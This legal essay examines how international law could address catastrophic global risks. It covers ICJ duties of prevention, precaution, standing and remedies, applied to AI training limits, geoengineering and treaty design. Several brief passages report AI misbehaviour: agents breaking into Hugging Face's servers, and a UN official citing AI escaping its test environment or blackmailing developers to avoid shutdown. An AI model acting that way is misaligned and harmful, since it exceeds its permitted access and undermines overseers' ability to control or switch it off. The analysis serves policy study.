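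The Court said in paragraph 274 that the duty applies even where no harm has yet occurred. In paragraph 433 it added that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not", and its later examples of such acts included failing to regulate emissions or assess environmental impacts. On this approach, a government breaches its duty when it fails to supervise a dangerous project, and another state can complain while there is still time to stop the project.

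The Court treated both the duty to prevent genocide in the Srebrenica judgment and the environmental duty in the 2025 climate opinion as duties of conduct, and in 2025 it quoted the Srebrenica passage to explain due diligence. It did not explain why inaction breaches the environmental duty immediately but breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide follows. One possible reason is that the environmental duty includes separate steps, such as assessment and notification, that a state can plainly fail to take. Another is that climate change was already causing harm, so the judges had no need to consider carelessness that causes no harm.

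An earlier case supports the first explanation. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental impact of a road it was building beside the San Juan River, on the border with Nicaragua. The Court rejected Nicaragua's claim that Costa Rica had also failed to prevent significant harm, because Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused such harm. Judge Donoghue wrote separately that a lack of due diligence at the planning stage can make a state responsible even without material damage. That view fits the 2025 opinion better than the Srebrenica rule does, but no judgment has yet applied it to a danger that has harmed nobody.

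For now, a state worried about extinction has the best chance of proving a breach when the duty requires a specific step, such as a risk assessment. If the host state approved a project without one, its absence proves the breach, and the judges need not decide how likely the disaster was.

### Urgent orders and distant dangers

A final judgment can take many years, so a claimant would probably first ask for urgent orders, called provisional measures. The judges then consider, among other things, whether there is a "real and imminent risk" that the rights in dispute will suffer irreparable harm before the final decision.

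Claims about harm some way in the future have failed this test. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on the river between them. The judges refused by fourteen votes to one. They did not consider the threat of pollution imminent because neither mill would open before August 2007.

A claimant facing a global danger could argue that "imminent" should apply to the dangerous act rather than the resulting harm. The Court has said that a case is urgent when acts capable of causing irreparable harm could "occur at any moment". If a laboratory could release an organism next week, the release is imminent even if the organism would take years to spread. The parties would then dispute whether the risk is "real", and the Court has never said how probable the harm must be to meet that test.

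The Law of the Sea Convention is more favourable to claims of this kind. Article 290 allows urgent orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, as well as to protect the parties' own rights. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the United Kingdom from opening a plant at Sellafield that would make nuclear fuel containing plutonium. The tribunal did not think the situation was urgent enough to justify this. But it ordered the two governments to cooperate, saying that "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about the risks. Such an order places little burden on the defendant, so judges can reasonably make it on weaker evidence than they would need to halt a project.

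### Precaution and disputed probabilities

The precautionary principle deals with dangers that science has not yet established. In its best-known form, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of due diligence, so a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" fails in its duty.

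A claimant that invokes precaution must still prove its case. In its 2010 judgment on the pulp mills, the Court said that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof, so Argentina still had to produce evidence of the harm it alleged.

The precautionary principle also helps a claimant more when the probability of disaster is disputed than when it is agreed to be low. If one group of scientists puts the risk at one in twenty and another at one in a million, the host state cannot wait for them to agree before acting. But if everyone accepts one in a million, the principle has little uncertainty to address, and the claimant needs a rule that takes the size of the disaster into account.

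Such a rule exists, at least for environmental harm. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The articles are not a treaty, but the Court's 2025 statement that probability and severity must be assessed together supports the same approach. Neither text specifies the probability below which a state may ignore a risk.

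Courts have good reason to require some evidence, however terrible the alleged disaster, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by imagining a bad enough outcome. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create black holes that would destroy the earth. The judges held that the size of the feared damage did not excuse her from showing at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster.

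In climate cases, judges can rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the research. The International Court of Justice treated the panel's reports as the best available science and called the risk "indisputably established". A court considering a new technology may have only the developer's own estimate and a few opposing experts. It can appoint its own experts, but they cannot measure the frequency of an event that has never occurred.

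### Two risks, ranked twice

The following numbers are invented. A research project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people within the next ten years. A neglected dam on a border has a 95% chance of collapsing within a month, which would kill 10,000 people downstream.

| | Research project | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster | 1% over ten years | 95% within a month |
| Deaths if it happens | 8,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
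| Expected deaths | 80,000,000 | 9,500 |
| Probability during a four-year court case | 0.4%, if the risk is spread evenly | At least 95% |
| Real and imminent risk? | Doubtful | Almost certainly |

Expected deaths are the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. By that measure, the project is more than 8,000 times as bad as the dam. Even over just the four years of the case, the project would account for 32 million expected deaths. Yet a court would very probably order repairs to the dam and might well refuse to stop the project, because there is a 99.6% chance that the project will have killed no one by the time of the judgment.

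The word "imminent" seems a serious flaw in the legal test. It makes sense when a court can step in later if the danger grows, but not if the disaster would come without warning and leave no court.

Ranking cases only by expected deaths would also be a mistake. On the same figures, the project would still rank above the dam if the project's risk were only about one in 800,000. No expert can reliably distinguish that risk from one in ten million, whereas an engineer can inspect a dam. Governments would also have a strong incentive to invent tiny risks of extinction to block their rivals' projects.

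A better approach would require a claimant to show a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe, but still require a credible account of how the disaster could happen. Judges could match the order to the evidence. A 1% risk that several independent experts take seriously would justify a pause, while a weaker case might justify only an order to assess the risk and share the results. The host state could object that a pause would also cause deaths, perhaps by delaying a possible cure for a disease. That is a fair reason to keep a pause short, but a delay, unlike extinction, can usually be made up.

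### What the court could order

If the claimant proves a breach, the remedies depend on whether the breach is continuing and whether anyone has suffered loss. They work very differently when the project has already ended safely:

| Remedy | Does it need an identifiable beneficiary? | After a project that ended without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation | No | Only if the breach continues in some form |
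| Guarantees of non-repetition | No | Yes, if there is reason to fear a repeat |
| Satisfaction | Formally yes, but a declaration of breach does not | A declaration |
| Restitution | Only when something must go back to someone | Perhaps the destruction of dangerous material |
| Compensation | Yes | None, because there is no loss to pay for |

**Cessation**, or ending the breach, is the most important remedy for a continuing danger. It protects the international community's interest in having the rule obeyed, so no one has to name a victim. In the climate opinion, the Court said that cessation may require a state to revoke the laws or permits that constitute the breach.

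A court can order a state to stop a breach only if the breach is still going on and the duty is still in force. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand. France later agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but let them leave early. By the time arbitrators ruled in 1990, the three years were over, so they could not order France to send the agents back. Similarly, if a ban covers only the *creation* of a dangerous virus, the state has no continuing duty once someone has made it, even though the danger remains. Under a ban on *keeping* the virus, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, the breach lasts as long as the state keeps it, so a court could order the state to stop.

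**Guarantees of non-repetition** also need no particular beneficiary, because they concern the future. A promise may be enough, as in 2001, when the Court accepted an American commitment to train officials after the United States failed to tell two German brothers, later executed in Arizona, of their right to consular help. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, went further by setting operating rules for a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged farms in the United States. A court could in principle similarly order a government to license and inspect dangerous laboratories. But the International Law Commission describes such guarantees as rather exceptional, and a claimant would need a reason to expect another breach.

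**Satisfaction** covers injury that money or restoration cannot repair, usually through an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. Because it is a form of reparation, an uninjured state can claim it only on behalf of others. Even so, a court can declare that a state broke the law without deciding who deserves an apology. That declaration would settle that the project was unlawful and make it harder for the government to approve another.

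**Restitution** means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. For climate damage, the Court mentioned rebuilding infrastructure and restoring ecosystems. When a breach has only made the world more dangerous, restitution could mean dismantling a device or destroying a virus. This would benefit everyone, but no particular victim would get anything back, and in practice it would be hard to distinguish from cessation. Restitution would not work for knowledge, because scientists would still know how to produce samples that a court had ordered a state to destroy.

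**Compensation** is the least suitable remedy for a global risk. It requires a loss that can be valued in money, a sufficiently direct link between the loss and the breach, and a recipient. Damage to nature can qualify, as in 2018, when the Court awarded Costa Rica 120,000 dollars for the loss of environmental goods and services in a wetland that Nicaragua had damaged. The wetland was on Costa Rican territory, so it was clear who should be paid. For damage to the open ocean or the atmosphere, states would have to agree on a fund or an institution to receive the money.

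The 80 million expected deaths in the example are a good reason to stop the project, but a state cannot be ordered to pay for them as damage if no harm occurs. A government that risks everyone's lives therefore owes no compensation if the disaster doesn't happen, and if it does, there may be nobody left to claim any, so the threat of having to pay can hardly deter it. A state that spent money on monitoring or protection because of the breach might recover those costs, but they would be tiny compared with the risk.

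A claim for compensation can fail even when the victims are known. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Bosnia received no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, because the judges could not be sufficiently certain that Serbia would have stopped it by doing its duty. They considered a declaration of the breach appropriate satisfaction. The Rohingya are in a stronger position because the Court found in its November 2026 judgment that Myanmar itself had committed genocide. A state whose fault was poor supervision of a private laboratory would be closer to Serbia's position, and could argue that the accident might have happened even under careful supervision.

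### People who are not yet born

In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice described present generations as trustees of humanity, who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. It required governments to take future generations' interests into account when they carry out their duties. But it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules and did not give future people claims of their own. Its list of remedies provides for reparation to "injured States".

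Some judges have gone further and accepted that courts can protect people not yet born. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and future ones. In 1995, when New Zealand tried and failed to reopen the nuclear tests case, Judge Weeramantry wrote that the International Court of Justice should see itself as a trustee of the rights of future generations, much as a national court protects an infant who cannot speak for itself.

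The comparison works for people who will eventually live. Someone born in 2100 will have to cope with the climate she inherits, and it is natural to say that a guardian may speak for her now. But large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so under a different climate policy she might never have been born. It is then hard to say that the actual policy made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

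Extinction raises the deeper objection that people who never exist cannot hold a claim. A trustee for unborn grandchildren has no one to account to if none are ever born.

The best reply is that the duty is owed to states and people alive now, even if later generations are part of the reason for it. The person who can enforce a promise need not be the one who benefits. If two neighbours agree to preserve a wood for whoever lives there next, either can object when the other starts felling trees. Article 48 distinguishes the state that complains from the "beneficiaries of the obligation". Germany's Constitutional Court similarly held in 2021 that future generations do not yet have enforceable rights, but that young people already alive could complain that weak climate targets would force drastic limits on their freedom later.

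This reply is enough to support cessation and guarantees of non-repetition, which need no injured person. It does not support reparation for people who will never live, but no court could deliver that anyway. Its main weakness is that those who are owed a duty can usually release others from it. If every government agreed to allow a project that might end humanity, none of them could complain of a breach. Such an agreement would not remove a duty owed to later generations, but it would remove one owed only to existing states unless that duty arose from a peremptory norm.

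## Limits on artificial intelligence and other global-scale technologies

International law bans biological weapons but sets no comparable limit on solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the earth to cool it) or on how capable an AI system may become.

| Technology | Binding limit | To whom states owe it | Can a court hear a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty bans developing, making or keeping them | The other parties, probably all of them together | The treaty names no court, but a party may complain to the UN Security Council |
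| Solar geoengineering | None on peaceful use, only general duties to prevent environmental harm | All states, if the 2025 climate opinion extends to it | Only with the defendant's consent, or perhaps under the Law of the Sea Convention if it pollutes the ocean |
| AI | None on capability, only general principles in a 2024 Council of Europe treaty | The parties to that treaty | No, the parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other means they agree on |

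Even the ban on biological weapons is hard to enforce. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 2022 Russia became the first party to use the Convention's complaint procedure, alleging that the United States supported weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

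Solar geoengineering is closer to the climate cases. If it changed rainfall, some countries could probably show a loss of their own. In 2022 an American start-up launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and Mexico announced a ban the following January. Mexico could do this because it controlled the launch site, whereas a distant country would have had only the general duties to rely on.

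Consider again the company that trains an AI system past a safety limit. The host state knew of the plan and approved it without much scrutiny, and the training did no detectable harm. If governments had set the limit only in a declaration, a distant state that objects would have to find a binding duty elsewhere.

### The claimed duty to regulate AI

The fullest argument that such a duty already exists comes from three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. It has five steps:

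1. AI might cause human extinction, and scientists disagree about whether it will.
2. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting against serious or irreversible damage.
3. This is a general principle of international law, not just a rule about the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
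5. States must therefore regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction.

Step 4 has good support. The right to life is protected by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and by customary international law. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said that a state can violate this right by ignoring a reasonably foreseeable threat to life, even if nobody dies. The threat need not come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters, so a state could not escape that duty by arguing that nobody controlled the AI system.

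The threat is also easier to call foreseeable now than when the article appeared. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which describes serious safety and security risks from the most advanced models. A host state whose leader signed it could hardly claim that it was unaware of any danger.

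Step 3 is weaker, as the article's own footnotes show. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote that outside environmental law the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that general international law confines the principle to the environment. Druzin and his co-authors reply that states have also adopted precaution in treaties on food safety, chemicals and biotechnology, and that environmental law was always partly about protecting people. This shows that governments often choose precaution for particular subjects, but not that they have accepted it for every dangerous technology.

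Step 2 has a similar gap. The Rio Declaration removes one excuse for delay, but lawyers disagree about whether precaution requires action or only justifies it. On the second reading, which Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, a government can cite precaution to defend AI restrictions against a trade complaint, but it breaks no rule by doing nothing. The distant state would then have no claim based on precaution.

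The human rights cases behind step 4 also support it less than they first seem to. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders about sea-level rise that might make their islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. It found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to act. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights did find a violation of the right to life, but in that case a methane explosion at a rubbish tip had already killed 39 people, and experts had warned of the danger two years earlier.

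The best precedent for the argument is probably *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), about a gold mine that used cyanide. The European Court of Human Rights invoked the precautionary principle and found that Romania had failed to assess the risks properly, although the family could not prove that the mine had made their son ill. But the case concerned pollution, followed an actual spill, and involved the right to private and family life.

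John McGinnis, an American law professor, objects to AI regulation on different grounds. He argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so governments should wait until they know more before regulating against those risks. Druzin and his co-authors answer that the precautionary principle calls for *cost-effective* measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, not proof that the benefits exceed the costs. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

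That is a good argument against having no regulation at all, but it does not show which measure a government should choose. An independent safety test costs little compared with a large training run. A long halt could be very expensive, and patients could die if it delayed medical advances. The right to life protects them too.

The article deliberately leaves open what form regulation should take, and human rights courts usually let states choose the means. So even if every step of the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to assess, license and supervise dangerous AI projects. It does not make the declared limit law. The host state may have breached this narrower duty by approving the project with little scrutiny. If it had commissioned a serious independent review and then allowed the training, it probably would not have breached anything.

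### The no-harm rule

The customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, often called the no-harm rule, is a firmer starting point because nobody seriously doubts that it exists and it binds states that have not joined the human rights treaties. China, for example, signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention may not cover every kind of harm from AI, because they apply only to activities that threaten other countries through their "physical consequences". A biological virus designed with the help of AI would meet that description. An AI system that copied itself onto foreign computers might not, at least until it damaged something physical, such as a power grid.

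The International Court of Justice stated an older, broader version of the rule in *Corfu Channel* (1949), when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court said that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. This could cover an AI system that breaks into foreign networks. But AI training that has harmed nobody may not yet violate any state's rights. Governments have also listed a similar rule only as a voluntary norm in UN reports on cybersecurity.

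The distant state could plead both duties. The right to life covers any kind of threat, but the argument from it relies on a disputed use of precaution. The no-harm rule is settled law, though it was developed mainly for environmental harm. The state's best evidence under either duty would be the absence of a risk assessment.

### Can the distant state complain?

If the host state has joined the Covenant, the distant state can probably invoke the right to life as a fellow party. The Human Rights Committee has said that every party has a legal interest in every other party's performance of its obligations. The distant state could therefore complain that the host state endangered its own citizens.

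A claim about the host state's own population avoids a difficult dispute over whether states owe human rights duties to people abroad. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that a state can owe such duties to people across a border when activities on its territory harm them. The European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in this way in the Portuguese climate case.

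The International Court of Justice has called the no-harm rule a duty owed to all only in relation to greenhouse gases. When invoking that rule, the distant state might therefore do better to rely on the threat to its own people.

A binding treaty limit on AI training could put the distant state in a stronger position. If one dangerous system could kill everyone, such a limit resembles a disarmament rule, because other countries' restraint achieves little once a single country breaks it. Every other party, even one with no AI industry, could then claim to be an injured state under Article 42(b)(ii). A trivial breach that added no danger would not support this claim, because it would not *radically* change anyone's position.

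### Whose conduct is it?

The training was the company's act, and it does not become the host state's act merely because the state licensed the company, taxed it, bought its products or even gave it large subsidies. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan rebels known as the contras, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because American officials had not controlled the operations in which the abuses took place.

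The answer would change if the host state's army had commissioned the system and directed the training run. Otherwise, the distant state must complain about the host state's failure to regulate. It could not bring a human rights claim against the company because, as Druzin and his co-authors explain, international human rights law does not yet bind companies directly, and the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights are not legally binding.

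### A court and an order

The Covenant has no clause giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. The distant state also could not rely on a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to sue the United States or China, though it might be able to sue the United Kingdom that way.

The Covenant has an optional procedure for complaints between states, which the United States has accepted. Another state that has accepted it could bring the complaint to the Human Rights Committee. But the Committee could only help the two governments look for a settlement and report on the facts, and states have almost never used the procedure. The UN General Assembly could also request a non-binding advisory opinion.

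Human rights courts are a more realistic possibility if the host state is in Europe or has accepted the Inter-American Court. Druzin and his co-authors see the existence of these tribunals as a main advantage of relying on the right to life. However, individuals would struggle to show that they were victims of a danger spread evenly over everyone, and the European Court has relaxed this requirement for associations only in climate cases.

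If a court does have jurisdiction, the remedies it can order depend on how the distant state describes the breach. If the host state had to prevent training above the limit, its breach ended with the training. The court could declare that the state had broken the law and perhaps require better licensing in future. If the host state must supervise a dangerous system, its breach is harder to prove because the duty is vaguer, but it continues for as long as the system exists without supervision. The court could then order independent testing and forbid anyone to run the system until the tests are complete.

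An order to delete the model would go further. It would resemble an order to destroy an illegal stock of a virus, except that someone can quickly copy a model's files and hide them almost anywhere. The judges would need inspectors to check for remaining copies, and even a thorough inspection might miss one.

### The prosecutor's case

The prosecutor in the third country has an even weaker case. No existing international crime covers recklessly creating a risk that harmed nobody, and a crime of omnicide limited to intentional destruction would not cover it either. She would have to rely on her own country's endangerment law, but extradition would be unlikely and the officials could still claim immunity.

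Druzin and his co-authors argue that a state's duty to protect life includes investigating and prosecuting developers whose systems violate it. They reject the excuse that nobody can predict what a complex system will do, and argue that going ahead despite a grave and unpredictable risk should increase a developer's responsibility. This makes moral sense, but the duty would fall mainly on the host state, and they apply it to AI attacks that have already happened.

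An AI incident with a named victim doesn't require universal jurisdiction or standing for outside states, because the victim can turn to ordinary national law. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* describes one such incident, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Calls for red lines

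On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He called on the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain to agree on red lines, or things AI must never be allowed to do. His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off.

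The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI, warning of existential risk* (2026) points out that the Council cannot bind states. A year earlier, more than 200 public figures had asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, but no such agreement existed when Türk spoke. The European Union bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But according to The Next Web, none of these bans limits a system's capabilities.

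The call that Finland and Norway led two weeks later went beyond a general warning and sought mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He thought it too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). In November the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" for building safe AI.

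None of these statements is a treaty, but their wording could matter later. The International Court of Justice relied on the phrase "common concern of humankind" when it held that the parties to the climate treaties owe their duties to one another collectively. If governments put similar words into a framework convention on AI, a court could reason the same way, though the convention would still need to contain duties. Framework conventions often state principles and leave the limits to later agreements, so the one Singapore has in mind might at first give outsiders very little to enforce.

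### The White House accord

The commitments that President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 are more specific. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and try to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as The Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump compared the document to a constitution and stressed that he had signed it as president.

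The voluntary Super Intelligence Accord gives other states nothing to enforce. It creates no legally binding rules even within the United States, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, and no other government is a party. A state's promise can bind it, as France's 1974 promise to end its atmospheric nuclear tests did, but only if the state intends to be bound. The accord is expressly voluntary and mainly describes what companies will do, which suggests that the United States did not intend to be bound.

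### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. A new federal agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any such system, and advanced AI development would pause until the agency had rules in place. Anyone who tried to break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company that tried would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", in which the government would shut it down and dissolve it.

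Gizmodo judges that the bill has little chance of passing under the current administration. Sanders announced it before releasing the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so the official summary is the best guide to its definition of superintelligent AI. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", systems that could be easily modified to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

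Both parts of the definition would be hard to apply. Existing systems match skilled people at many tasks, so a company and a prosecutor could disagree about whether the ban covers products already on sale. Letting a system try to disempower humanity would also be an unsafe way to test whether it can.

The bill would be an ordinary American law, so it would not entitle other states to complain if the government failed to enforce it. But it has two features that would be useful in a treaty. Breaking the ban would itself be the crime, so a prosecutor would not need to identify a victim or estimate the risk. The maximum sentence of 20 years would also make extradition much easier than the one-year sentence for endangerment in French law. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, and those agreements could give other states the right to complain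 about a failure to enforce the ban.

### What a treaty would need

For outsiders to enforce an AI limit reliably, a treaty would need a precise limit, a statement that each party owes it to all the others, a clause giving a court jurisdiction, and a duty to extradite or prosecute offenders. Existing treaties contain these to very different degrees:

| Element | Convention against Torture | Biological Weapons Convention | Council of Europe AI convention |
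|---|---|---|---|
| Precise limit | Yes, a ban on a defined act | Partly, because it depends on whether there is a peaceful purpose | No |
| Statement that duties are owed to all parties | No, but the International Court of Justice inferred it | No, though the preamble speaks of "all mankind" | No |
| Court clause | Yes, but parties may opt out | No | No |
| Duty to extradite or prosecute | Yes | No | No |

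The Council of Europe's AI convention comes closest to setting a limit in Article 16(4), which requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. A party that makes this assessment and decides against both has complied with the article.

A precise limit could be set on the amount of computation used in training, which inspectors can measure, or on a dangerous ability, which is closer to what people fear. Limits on computation go out of date as developers learn to do more with less, while limits on abilities invite disputes about tests. A sensible treaty might ban unapproved training above a fixed amount of computation and let a technical body lower that amount. It should also forbid states to allow such training, rather than only require them to make reasonable efforts to prevent it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a still stronger model because it makes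 states internationally responsible for private companies' activities in space.

A new treaty could state in one sentence who is owed the duty, for instance that each party owes its obligations to all the others and that any party may invoke a breach, whether or not it has suffered harm. Judges have been willing to infer this from a treaty's purpose, but there is no reason to leave it to inference when drafting a new one.

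An AI treaty should let a party ask a court for urgent orders at once and negotiate while the case is pending. The steps that the Convention against Torture requires before a lawsuit can take six months or more, and a company could finish a training run in that time. The treaty should also require a long notice period for withdrawal. Otherwise, a government could leave shortly before its companies broke the limit.

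The duty to extradite or prosecute needs a defined crime, such as knowingly training a system above the limit or authorising someone else to do so. Each party would have to give its courts jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory. The treaty should also expressly exclude functional immunity for this crime, since otherwise ministers who approved the project might escape trial even if the executives were prosecuted.

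These four elements would be of limited use without evidence. The Gambia could prove its case against Myanmar because UN investigators had spent years collecting statements. A distant state would have no comparable way to learn what happened inside a data centre unless the treaty provided for inspections and let every party see the results.

Campaigners have published drafts of a treaty against superintelligence, which contribute most to the second element. In the preamble to one draft, the parties would declare their alarm that superintelligence could kill everyone and affirm the need for joint action. A court could readily infer from this that they owe their duties to one another collectively. The same draft cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent and treats verification as essential. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause sending disputes to a court, which is why the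 Marshall Islands had to rely on general declarations. If an AI treaty copied it on this point, inspectors could discover a breach, but the treaty would not itself allow any party to sue over it.

### Learning from the International Criminal Court

Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that arms control may be an incomplete model for treaty drafters, because weapons treaties mostly regulate governments, whereas private companies are likely to develop the most dangerous AI. Pearce therefore thinks the strengths and weaknesses of the International Criminal Court deserve study, since it is the leading example of an international body that enforces rules directly against persons other than states.

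He is interested in the Court's rule of *complementarity*, under which it acts only when national authorities are unwilling or genuinely unable to do so. He is also interested in the Rome Statute's detailed duties to cooperate, because an illegal AI project might have its data centre, staff and headquarters in different countries. He thinks anyone designing a new institution could also learn from the Court's political troubles over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy.

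Pearce concedes that the comparison has limits, since the Court tries individuals, not companies, and for crimes far more heinous than exceeding a training limit. He doubts that governments would ever put AI development under an international criminal court. He instead suggests penalties like the EU's fines, with enough international oversight to stop a company that develops AI unlawfully in one country from profiting from it in another.

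Complementarity is the most useful of these ideas, because it would let outsiders act only when the host state does not enforce the limit itself. The cooperation rules are a less encouraging model. Mongolia did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024, and Hungary did not arrest Benjamin Netanyahu when he visited in 2025, although both countries were members of the Court and it had issued warrants for both men. If members will not always arrest people accused of war crimes, they may be even less willing to act against the head of a company on which their economy depends.

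### Would the leading AI powers join?

One objection to strong enforcement clauses is that they would keep out the states that matter most. Neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court or accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In 2005, after losing a case about foreigners on death row, the United States withdrew from the protocol that had let other states sue it over consular rights. Even a perfect treaty would leave most of the leading AI companies free to ignore the limit if neither country joined.

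The objection is strongest against a compulsory court clause. Both countries joined the Convention against Torture, but each opted out of the clause that let Belgium sue Senegal. Both also joined the convention on nuclear material, which requires states to extradite or prosecute. This suggests they might accept a precise limit and a new crime more readily than a court. In the negotiations on crimes against humanity, governments have likewise been quicker to propose new offences than to accept supervision.

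Negotiators could therefore let parties opt out of the court clause, but not out of the limit, the inspections or the duty to prosecute. Every party would still owe compliance with the limit to all the others. Those that accepted the court's jurisdiction could sue one another, and the rest could accept it later. The court might have no power over the two most important states for years. That seems acceptable if those states would otherwise take on no obligations at all, although a limit without inspections would be a poor compromise.

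Countries outside the leading pair can also act in some ways without standing. A state may generally decide what companies sell in its territory, so a group of states could refuse to admit any AI system whose developer broke the limit. This would close much of the loophole that worries Pearce. If the host state complained to the WTO, even the weaker reading of precaution would help the group, because trade judges have let governments base health measures on the views of a respected minority of scientists. States that supply chips or the machines to make them could also refuse to sell to such a developer, subject to their trade commitments. Neither measure would stop a company with enough chips and a large enough market at home.
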